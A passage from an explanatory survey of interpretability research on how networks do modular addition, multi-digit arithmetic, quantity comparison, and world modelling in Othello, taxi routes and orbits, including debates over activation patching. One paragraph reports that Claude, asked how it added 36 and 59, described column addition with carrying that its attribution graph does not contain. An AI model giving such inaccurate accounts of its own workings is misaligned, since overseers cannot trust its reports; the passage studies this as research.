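The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. With w = 2π/7, it is 0.90 for 5 + 4, where a − b = 1, so the right answer scores 0.90 and its closest rivals 0.56. For 6 + 3, where a − b = 3, the factor is 0.22 and the scores are 0.22 and 0.14. The right answer still scores highest, but the gap has shrunk from 0.34 to 0.08, and small errors elsewhere in the network can eliminate it. When p is even, some pairs fail completely. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre although their sums differ.

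Other frequencies can fill the gaps, because pairs that are far apart on one circle may be close together on another. For p = 7 the factor is:

| a − b (modulo 7) | w = 2π/7 | w = 4π/7 | w = 6π/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 6 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 2 or 5 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Adding all three frequencies gives 6 + 3 a score of 1.75 for the right answer and at most 0.22 for a wrong one.

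Zhong and colleagues saw the same thing in their trained network. When they kept only one circle, the network answered 32.8% of all pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention scored 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b. Each circle in the Pizza network thus gives a local regularity whose regime depends on a − b, and combining the circles gives a nearly global rule.

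It would have been easy to mistake one algorithm for the other. When the researchers isolated a circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variance in the network's scores. The Clock formula accounted for about 75%, which might have looked like a decent fit if nobody had tried the Pizza formula. A probe would not have helped much to tell them apart, since both networks place the numbers on circles.

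A better test relies on the Pizza algorithm adding the embeddings of a and b before doing anything else. Nudging either embedding should therefore have the same effect on a score. Zhong and colleagues found that these effects were 99% similar in the network with fixed attention and 33% similar in the one with ordinary attention.

They could also move networks from one algorithm to the other by varying the mix of ordinary and fixed attention. As the share of ordinary attention grew, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch. They attribute this to extra width helping the ordinary layers more than it helps attention.

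These two algorithms are not the only possible ones. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task had clearly circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. The rest had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

### Are these really different algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one method. They find that in both kinds of network, a neuron's input follows a wave of a single frequency. After the ReLU, the neuron is active only for answers in one part of the circle for that frequency. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other sets of answers, and the correct answer is the one these sets have in common.

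The Chinese remainder theorem is the exact form of this idea. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks use overlapping sets of nearby answers instead of exact remainders, so the method also works when p is prime.

This account makes a prediction about the number of frequencies. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm if

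m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. Nanda and colleagues' network used five. The required number grows only with the logarithm of p, and the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained on a wide range of moduli followed this pattern.

Whether to count one algorithm or two depends on what we want to predict. The common description is enough to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will learn, but to predict which pairs it will get wrong after it loses a circle, we need to know whether the scores depend on a − b.

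The choice of mathematical tool also affects what researchers find. When they applied the usual Fourier transform to networks that multiply modulo p, they saw a mixture of all frequencies and no obvious pattern. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), these networks use exponents to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 5 = 3⁵ and 4 = 3⁴. To multiply 5 by 4, we add the exponents to get 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and 3³ leaves a remainder of 6, the correct answer. When the paper's analysis arranged the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained.

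A method can also find a regularity that isn't there. Kitouni and colleagues point out that principal component analysis, the usual way to find circles in embeddings, can produce waves from data that contain none. The evidence for circles in addition networks is better, because removing them destroys the network's ability to add. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that learned modular addition from pictures.

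### Can patching create the mechanism it finds?

In the addition networks, mathematics suggested which directions to examine. In a language model researchers often have to search for them. To patch along a direction v of length 1, they change only the part of h that lies along v:

h_new = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v,

where h′ comes from the other input. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, uses gradient descent to find a v for which this patch changes the output in the desired way.

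Makelov and colleagues argue that such a search can succeed with a direction that the network does not use. In their tiny network, the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected neuron h₁ with the inactive neuron h₂. Patching along v from x = 5 into x = 1 changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This looks like a successful transfer of x, although x normally reaches the output through h₃. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from h₁ and writes half of it into h₂, which is zero for every real input.

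They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to look for the signal about the position of the repeated name, once in the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed on average. A value above 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name.

| Patch | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
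|---|---|---|
| Along the direction from DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Answers flipped by the DAS direction | 4.2% | 74.8% |

In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output mostly eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP did not reproduce it. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. DAS could find an effective direction even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, so a working patch probably doesn't always reveal something the model has learned.

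In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had developed. They show that the check for an illusion can also reject the genuine direction in the tiny network. The neuron h₃ corresponds to v = (0, 0, 1). Removing the part of v that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ also counts as an illusion under this check.

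That result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and if we rescale the vector to that length, the output reaches 5. But the same happens with the supposedly illusory direction, because only one combination of activations affects this network's output. So the check doesn't distinguish the two directions, whether or not we rescale. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, since rotating its activations can swap the directions' roles. They rely more on GPT-2, where the MLP and the residual stream are separate parts.

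Wu and colleagues find the GPT-2 evidence weak as well. The direction in the MLP changed the answer in only 4% of cases, which they regard as a null result. A large percentage change in the model's preference can also be a small effect if the preference was tiny to begin with. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts often share a job, so one part can matter without changing the answer by itself. On average, the model preferred the right name by odds of about 33 to 1, so removing nearly half of that preference on the log scale is a real change.

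In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may simply encode the desired answer. They would instead train a direction on many examples and test it on others. Their criticism of the facts experiment is fair, but it does not apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences had new names, objects and templates.

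Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found the signal mainly in the residual stream after layer 8, with hardly any in the MLPs. They would treat a hidden pathway as an interesting fact about the network, while Makelov and colleagues want to know what the network does on ordinary inputs. Ordinary inputs are also what matter when looking for a regularity and its regime, so a patch along a direction needs to agree with a patch of the whole part and to work on inputs not used in the search.

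Unused pathways may still matter for changing a network. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a certain small weight edit. This could explain why researchers can overwrite a fact by editing a layer that does not seem to store it.

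## Do language models do arithmetic by one rule or by many?

Children learn an exact global rule for addition at school: add the last digits, carry a 1 if necessary, and move to the next column. A language model might have learned this rule, another exact procedure such as the Clock, or a collection of local rules that each help with only some sums. Arithmetic is useful for telling these apart because researchers can compute the right answer to any problem they choose.

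Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, has one token for each whole number from 0 to 999. After "226 − 68 =", it gives every token a score and should give "158" the highest. It does not read or write the digits separately, so it is not obvious how it could calculate column by column.

### Neurons with simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave each model addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, mostly with numbers up to 300. To locate the circuit, they took problems the model got right and replaced the activation of one attention head or MLP at a time with its activation from a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They measured how much probability moved from the original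 problem's answer to the other problem's answer.

In Llama3-8B, the arithmetic circuit needed only six attention heads for every operation except multiplication, which needed 20. The most important heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. When average activations replaced everything outside the circuit, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by how close the right answer's score came to the highest score.

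Within those later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, did most of the work. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and saw clear stripes and blocks. Some examples from Llama3-8B are:

| Operation | The neuron is active when | Numbers whose scores it raises most |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | the answer is between 150 and 180 | numbers in that range |
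| Subtraction | the answer is a multiple of 8 | 192, 384, 288 |
| Subtraction | the two numbers are equal | 0 |
| Addition | the answer has 6 as its tens digit | 164, 163, 464 |
| Addition | the first number is below 100 | no clear pattern |

Each neuron slightly raises the scores of many numbers, and most of the active neurons raise the score of the right answer. For 226 − 68, the rules "between 150 and 180" and "ends in 8" leave 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for the tens digit would leave only 158. Neurons like the last one in the table don't favour particular answers, but later neurons can use the information they provide. Nikankin and colleagues call this arrangement a "bag of heuristics".

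They also sorted the neurons automatically. For a rule that applies to k problems, they took the k problems on which a neuron was most active and calculated

match = (number of problems on both lists) / k.

The researchers gave a neuron a rule's label if its match with that rule was at least 0.6. For rules about the answer, they first multiplied the neuron's activity by how much it favours the right answer. 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation got at least one label.

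Both lists have k problems, so the match measures both precision and coverage, and a value of 0.6 means that 40% of the neuron's strongest responses fall outside the rule. Labels for broad rules are much weaker evidence than labels for narrow ones, because unrelated lists share more problems when the rule is broad. About 9% of the subtraction problems have an answer between 150 and 180, so unrelated lists would share about 9% of their problems, and 0.6 is a strong match. Half of all problems start with an even number, so for the rule "the first number is even" unrelated lists would reach 0.5.

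### Removing the heuristics

If the labels are right, removing the neurons for a rule should mainly harm the problems the rule applies to. When Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons with one label to zero, accuracy on those problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it generally fell less on other problems. They say accuracy did not collapse because some neurons are inactive on problems their rule should cover, and because several other rules still support the right answer.

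In a second test, the researchers identified which rules applied to each problem and removed the best-matching neurons for all of those rules together. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with other labels. Pythia-6.9B answered almost no problems correctly after losing 25 matching neurons per layer.

The models also make mistakes without any interference. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less. The errors probably occur because neurons are weak or inactive on problems that match their rule, although the difference in score was small.

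Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, which show when the heuristics appeared. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, from step 23,000 of 143,000, already relied on heuristics, and more of the final set appeared gradually after that. At each stage, neurons that kept their role until the end accounted for an average of 79% of what the heuristics contributed. There was no sign of a late switch to a different method, such as the one in networks that suddenly master modular addition long after fitting their training examples.

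### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, make the case for a more general rule. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that a model represents a number a as

helix(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where C is a matrix that they fitted separately for each layer. The first entry places the numbers along a line, and each pair of waves places them around a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line combined with a single circle would be an ordinary helix, the shape of a spring.

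To add two numbers, the model can add their angles on each circle, much as in the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59 the angles are:

| Period T | 36 | 59 | Sum | Remainder after dividing the answer by T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 1 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | 0 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

In principle, the circle with T = 100 gives 95 by itself, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with T = 10, they are 36° apart. The line is needed to tell 95 from 195.

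To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum and replaced the activation for the first number with the activation for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new answer by 8.34 on average. Using the activation predicted by the nine-term helix formula instead raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a fit with the first nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result is not just due to the formula being flexible enough to fit anything.

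Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the steps. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. But they could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices. This leaves the evidence for the Clock incomplete, because a network that uses the Pizza algorithm also ends up with waves in a + b, so the answer's helix does not establish which algorithm produced it. They also accept that the Clock could be one method among several, and they found that the answer's helix had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models.

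### Two paths to 95

In 2025, Anthropic researchers published attribution graphs on the Transformer Circuits Thread for Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to the prompt "calc: 36+59=". One path goes from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for answers near 92. Another goes from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 to a feature for answers ending in 5. A third path represents the size of the sum with moderate precision.

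The estimate of the sum can be rough. As long as it is off by less than 5, the closest number with the right last digit is the correct answer. Here the estimate is 92, and the closest number ending in 5 is 95.

Between the features for single numbers and the features for sums, the researchers found "lookup-table" features, such as one that is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9. They show that a step like this is necessary because no feature can detect "the answer is 5" directly from the two numbers. A feature's input before the threshold is u(a) + v(b) + c, with one term for each number and a constant. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. So a feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Lookup-table features may also be part of what Kantamneni and Tegmark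 were unable to isolate, although the researchers found these features in a different model.

The researchers checked the graph by reversing the activity of chosen features in the original model. Reversing the feature for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, which keeps the tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the feature for "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92. The two paths are therefore largely separate, but the graph does not predict exactly what happens when one of them is disrupted.

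The 6-and-9 feature is local in the numbers it applies to, covering only 2% of two-digit sums, but it works across many kinds of text. According to the companion paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, it is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. For example, the journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995, and the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

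The researchers also asked Claude how it got 95, and it answered that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph contains no such procedure. The model presumably learned to describe addition from people's explanations, so its description is poor evidence of how it adds.

### Do these accounts conflict?

The first two studies both include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their different conclusions can't be due only to different models. To a large extent, their conclusions describe the same neurons. For example, a neuron might detect numbers with a remainder of 2 after division by 5. The wave cos(2π(a − 2)/5) is 1 for these numbers, 0.31 for the numbers next to them and −0.81 for the rest. A neuron that subtracts 0.4 from this wave and applies a ReLU is therefore active only for the numbers with remainder 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading a circle with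 period 5, while Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic.

The ablation results are compatible with an exact rule. In the modular addition networks, too, each neuron is active only for answers in part of a circle, and removing some neurons would harm some answers more than others. Yet such a network can add every pair correctly. Many separate rules can also give exact results together. Fifty-five lookup-table features, one for each unordered pair of final digits, would give the correct last digit of every sum. Local rules amount to a global rule if together they cover every case and the model combines them correctly.

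The helix's circles have periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, so any pattern built from them repeats every 100 numbers. Such a pattern can't pick out the multiples of 8, which include 8 but not 108, so the circles don't explain the multiple-of-8 neuron in Llama3-8B. The Anthropic researchers found important features for numbers that start with certain digits, which waves don't describe well either. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's own tests, principal components did better than the helix for multiplying by 1.5 and for whole-number division by 5. The helix is good evidence that the models have a general way of representing numbers, but the evidence that a single rule then produces the answers is much weaker. These models are better described as applying many partial rules to a shared representation.

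### Larger numbers

Larger numbers should help to separate the possibilities, since column addition keeps working at any length, while a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 is no help with an answer in the thousands. The studies give some idea of what happens just above 100:

| Model | Accuracy on sums of 0–99 (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Accuracy on sums of 0–300 (Nikankin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
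| GPT-J | 80.5% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 77.2% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B / Llama 3 8B | 98.0% | 97% |

Some of the fall for the two older models is probably due to the prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions, which helped considerably, while Nikankin and colleagues gave only the problem. The size of the numbers also matters, since all three models did worse with larger numbers even below 100. GPT-J's internal representation also changes abruptly at 100, which is one reason the helix describes numbers only up to 99.

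The newer Llama models lose hardly any accuracy up to 300, so whatever rules they use cover that range well. Above 999, they have to split a number into several tokens. A model writes the start of its answer first, but the start can depend on the last digit. For example, the answer to 4,999 + 3,000 begins with 7, but the answer to 4,999 + 3,001 begins with 8. Neither study tested such sums, so it isn't safe to assume that the accuracy or the mechanism extends to them. Some models, such as Google's Gemma-2-9B, split every number into single digits and need extra steps even for 36 + 59. Nikankin and colleagues warn that such models might work differently.

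### Comparing quantities with units

Another test of one rule against many comes from a task with a very short exact rule. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They used open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families and several systems of length and mass units. If r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of the units, the first quantity is larger when the margin

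M = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

is positive. With logarithms to base 10, the example gives 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is larger, but only just.

The models were accurate when M was far from zero and much less so when it was close. This does not yet favour heuristics, because a model that converted the units correctly but with some noise would also struggle with close cases. Sasaki and colleagues therefore fitted surrogates, simple linear formulas that predict how strongly a model prefers one answer, and compared what information the formulas needed. For metric lengths and the model Qwen3-4B-Base, they explained these shares of the variance in new examples:

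| Information in the surrogate | All examples | Close examples (M between −0.2 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| The margin M | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences in number and in unit | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The crude information in the last row predicts the model's preferences best. A formula based on it gives the same result for 110 cm against 1.2 m as for 130 cm against 1.2 m, because in both cases the first number is larger and the second unit is larger. The formula must therefore get one of them wrong, and the model's preferences follow a similar pattern. The low figures for M in close examples are weaker evidence than they look, since M barely varies there and could not have explained much, but the 0.763 doesn't have this problem.

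Sasaki and colleagues used distributed alignment search for the causal test. They looked for one part of the activations that carries the difference between the numbers and another that carries the difference between the units, then replaced each with its value from a different question. The model's answer changed as predicted more often than when they searched for the two lengths on a common scale, or for the two numbers and two unit sizes separately. The same ranking held for other models and units.

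This test is good evidence that the models compare number with number and unit with unit, but it is not evidence that they do so crudely. Sasaki and colleagues predicted the new answer by adding the exact difference in number to the exact difference in unit, which is the correct rule for M with the terms grouped in a particular way. A model that carried out that rule perfectly would therefore pass. The evidence for crude cues comes from the surrogates, which are linear and could miss more complicated strategies.

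Sasaki and colleagues caution that their methods do not identify a unique mechanism. They count a rule as a heuristic if it gives a wrong answer for at least one pair of quantities. By this definition, comparing only the numbers and comparing only the units are both heuristics, but adding the two exact differences gives a rule that is always right.

They also looked at some answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It often converted the units explicitly and correctly, sometimes in both directions. For easy comparisons, it sometimes just noted that one quantity was clearly larger.

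## Do networks trained on games, routes and orbits learn the law behind the data?

Unlike an addition problem, which contains everything needed to solve it, a list of moves in a board game does not show the position on the board, so anyone who wants to predict the next legal move has to work out the position. The position is the game's state, the facts that determine what can happen next. The rules are the game's law, which determines how each move changes the state. A world model is an internal representation of the state and the law. A network might predict well because it has learned a world model, or because it has learned many local regularities that together produce nearly the same predictions.

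### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, even if they were placed many moves earlier. For example, if four squares in a row hold black, white, white and nothing, Black can play in the empty square and turn both white discs black.

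In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. It never received a board or the rules, and each of the 60 playable squares was a token with a random starting vector. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for a version trained on a much smaller set of championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from training. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

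They then trained probes to read each square's contents from the activations. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" got more than 20% of squares wrong in every layer of the network, but a probe with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong in the network's best layer.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly when its categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of disc colours. Let s be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then m = s·t is 1 for discs belonging to the player about to move and −1 for the opponent's. If the activations contain m and t, a linear probe can recover m but fails for colour, because s = m·t and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product.

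The failed probe's score fits this explanation. Nanda and colleagues report that the linear colour probe was about 75% accurate in most layers. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc would be right on about 73% of squares, averaged over a game.

They also tested whether the network uses this board. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream in each layer. They compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missing legal move and each included illegal move as an error. Editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues had found a similar effect with a more complicated method, even for positions that cannot occur in a legal game. This is good evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board state and uses it to choose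 moves.

The representation is not perfect. If each square is right 99.6% of the time and errors are independent, all 64 squares would be right only 77% of the time. The result extends to other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

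### Many rules for one board

Othello-GPT could compute its representation of the board with a compact procedure or with many local rules. The obvious procedure updates the board after each move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps. The model has only eight layers and cannot feed its finished board back into earlier layers, so it has to do much of the work in parallel.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes one of the network's rules. If a player has just moved to square A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The shift is wrong if B4 or C4 is actually "mine", and later layers then have to correct it.

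The report also found neurons that detect when a particular move is legal. Of the 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, individual neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected about three quarters almost perfectly. Removing such a neuron generally had little effect. In layers 3 to 6, it lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average, compared with a change of 0.03% for other squares. As with the arithmetic heuristics, no single rule seems to be essential.

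Readers of the report objected that many local checks can still be one algorithm. A short program that loops over all squares and directions becomes a long series of local checks when a computer runs it, and a parallel version might look like unrelated rules. They are right, but there is a way to test whether the checks are one algorithm. If one short description generates the rules, the same rule should appear all over the board, with only the squares changed. If each part of the board has its own exceptions, "bag of heuristics" is the better description.

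How Othello-GPT picks moves may also depend on the stage of the game. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which their probe read the whole board correctly and the first at which the network's top moves were all legal. From about move 30, the top moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the board. This still happened when the probe had to read only 90% of the board correctly, or only the squares that made the moves legal. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Yet editing the network's internal board after move 30 still changed its moves correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network therefore seems to use both the board and some late-game shortcuts.

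Some game-playing networks may not work only in this way. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents its best future moves, and that these representations are crucial to its output in some positions. But Leela learned to play well, while Othello-GPT only had to name legal moves.

### Taxi routes with detours

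Checking whether a model predicts legal next moves is a weak test of its world model, because different states often allow the same moves. Two street corners, for example, may both allow turning left, turning right and driving straight on. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore looked at longer continuations. They trained transformers on taxi routes and asked them for routes between pairs of places that had not occurred together in training.

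If two routes end at the same corner, a model should allow the same continuations after both. A model trained on random routes did so in 100% of comparisons that checked only the next turn, but in 50% of those that checked continuations long enough to tell different places apart.

The detour test replaced some of the model's turns with other legal turns. A driver with a correct map can still reach the destination after a wrong turn. The taxi models often could not, which showed that the street map implied by their routes was incoherent, even though the routes had looked fine without detours.

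When Vafa, Chen and colleagues ran the same test on the two versions of Othello-GPT, the version trained on random games produced nearly perfect games after any detour, while the version trained on championship games failed immediately. The random games were more varied, and there were far more of them, so this comparison does not show which difference mattered.

### The inductive bias probe

All these tests evaluate a trained network on its original task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the network learns a new one. Newton's laws allowed physicists to solve problems unrelated to predicting orbits, so a network that had learned those laws should have a similar advantage on new tasks.

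Their method measures inductive bias, which is a learning algorithm's tendency to choose some functions over others when the data leave a choice. They fine-tune copies of the network on many small datasets whose outputs depend only on the state, and look at how each copy handles new inputs. Let φ(x) be the state after input x, and let m_D be the network after fine-tuning on dataset D. When the outputs are 0 or 1, the two scores are

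R-IB = E[1{m_D(x) = m_D(x′)}], over pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′),

D-IB = 1 − E[1{m_D(x) = m_D(x′)}], over pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

R-IB measures whether the network respects states by giving the same answer whenever the state is the same. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states. One of their test cases is a walker on a line of positions who starts at position 1 and can move left (L), move right (R) or stay. The sequences "R" and "R, R, L" both lead to position 2, while "R, R" leads to position 3. Suppose that four fine-tuned copies give these answers:

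| Copy | After R (position 2) | After R, R, L (position 2) | After R, R (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answers for position 2 match in three copies out of four, so R-IB is 0.75. The answers differ in three of the eight comparisons between position 2 and position 3, so D-IB is 0.375. Both scores are necessary, since a network that always answers 1 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero.

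Vafa and colleagues assigned 0 or 1 to each state at random. Two different states then get the same label half the time, so even a perfect network would have a raw D-IB of about 0.5. They rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Each score comes from 100 datasets of 100 examples. The table gives results for a line of five positions and for Othello, with and without training on the original sequences. LSTMs and Mamba-2 are networks that read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running memory.

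| Network | Trained on sequences first? | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | no | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | yes | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | no | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | yes | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | no | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2 | yes | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

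All the trained networks chose legal moves at least 99% of the time, but none came close to perfect scores on Othello. Training the transformer on games did not improve its R-IB and lowered its D-IB.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group boards by their legal moves. They therefore split D-IB into pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on the first kind and 0.63 on the second, so it was more likely to confuse boards that allow the same moves. They also fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, and the predicted board often had some wrong squares but the same legal moves as the true board.

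The Othello scores apply only to openings, because the test inputs were the first ten moves of games that all led to one board. These inputs were used because in a random sample, nearly all sequences that reach the same board are reorderings of the same moves, which a network could detect without representing the board. Learning random labels is also an odd task for a network that represents each square separately. Two boards that differ by one disc have similar activations, so the network will tend to give them the same answer, which lowers D-IB even if it represents the board correctly. A low R-IB is harder to explain if the network represents the board correctly.

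The evidence that these scores predict success on new tasks also has a problem. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks on three questions about the board, such as which player has more discs. They compared the results with the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), which rises when either score improves, and reported strong correlations without their signs. For accuracy on one question, about discs along the edge, they reported a correlation of 0.96. Their published scores give −0.96, so the networks with better ratios did worse. Most of this negative correlation comes from an untrained network with a D-IB of 0.99 and poor accuracy. Training on games improved accuracy on all three questions for all five kinds of network. The transformer's accuracy on which player has more discs rose from 75% to 96%. Training had clearly taught the networks something useful for answering questions about the board, although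 the transformer scored lower on the probe.

### From orbits to forces

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 AU, where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and treated each bin as a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

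In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Since these are continuous, the inductive bias probe needs a more general score,

Î(x, x′) = −E[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²],

which is higher when the fine-tuned copies give similar outputs for two inputs. Vafa and colleagues calculated the same score for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. They then plotted the transformer's score against the oracle's. A transformer that extrapolated from the Newtonian state would follow the diagonal, but theirs did not. It often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

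Next, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives its size as

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²,

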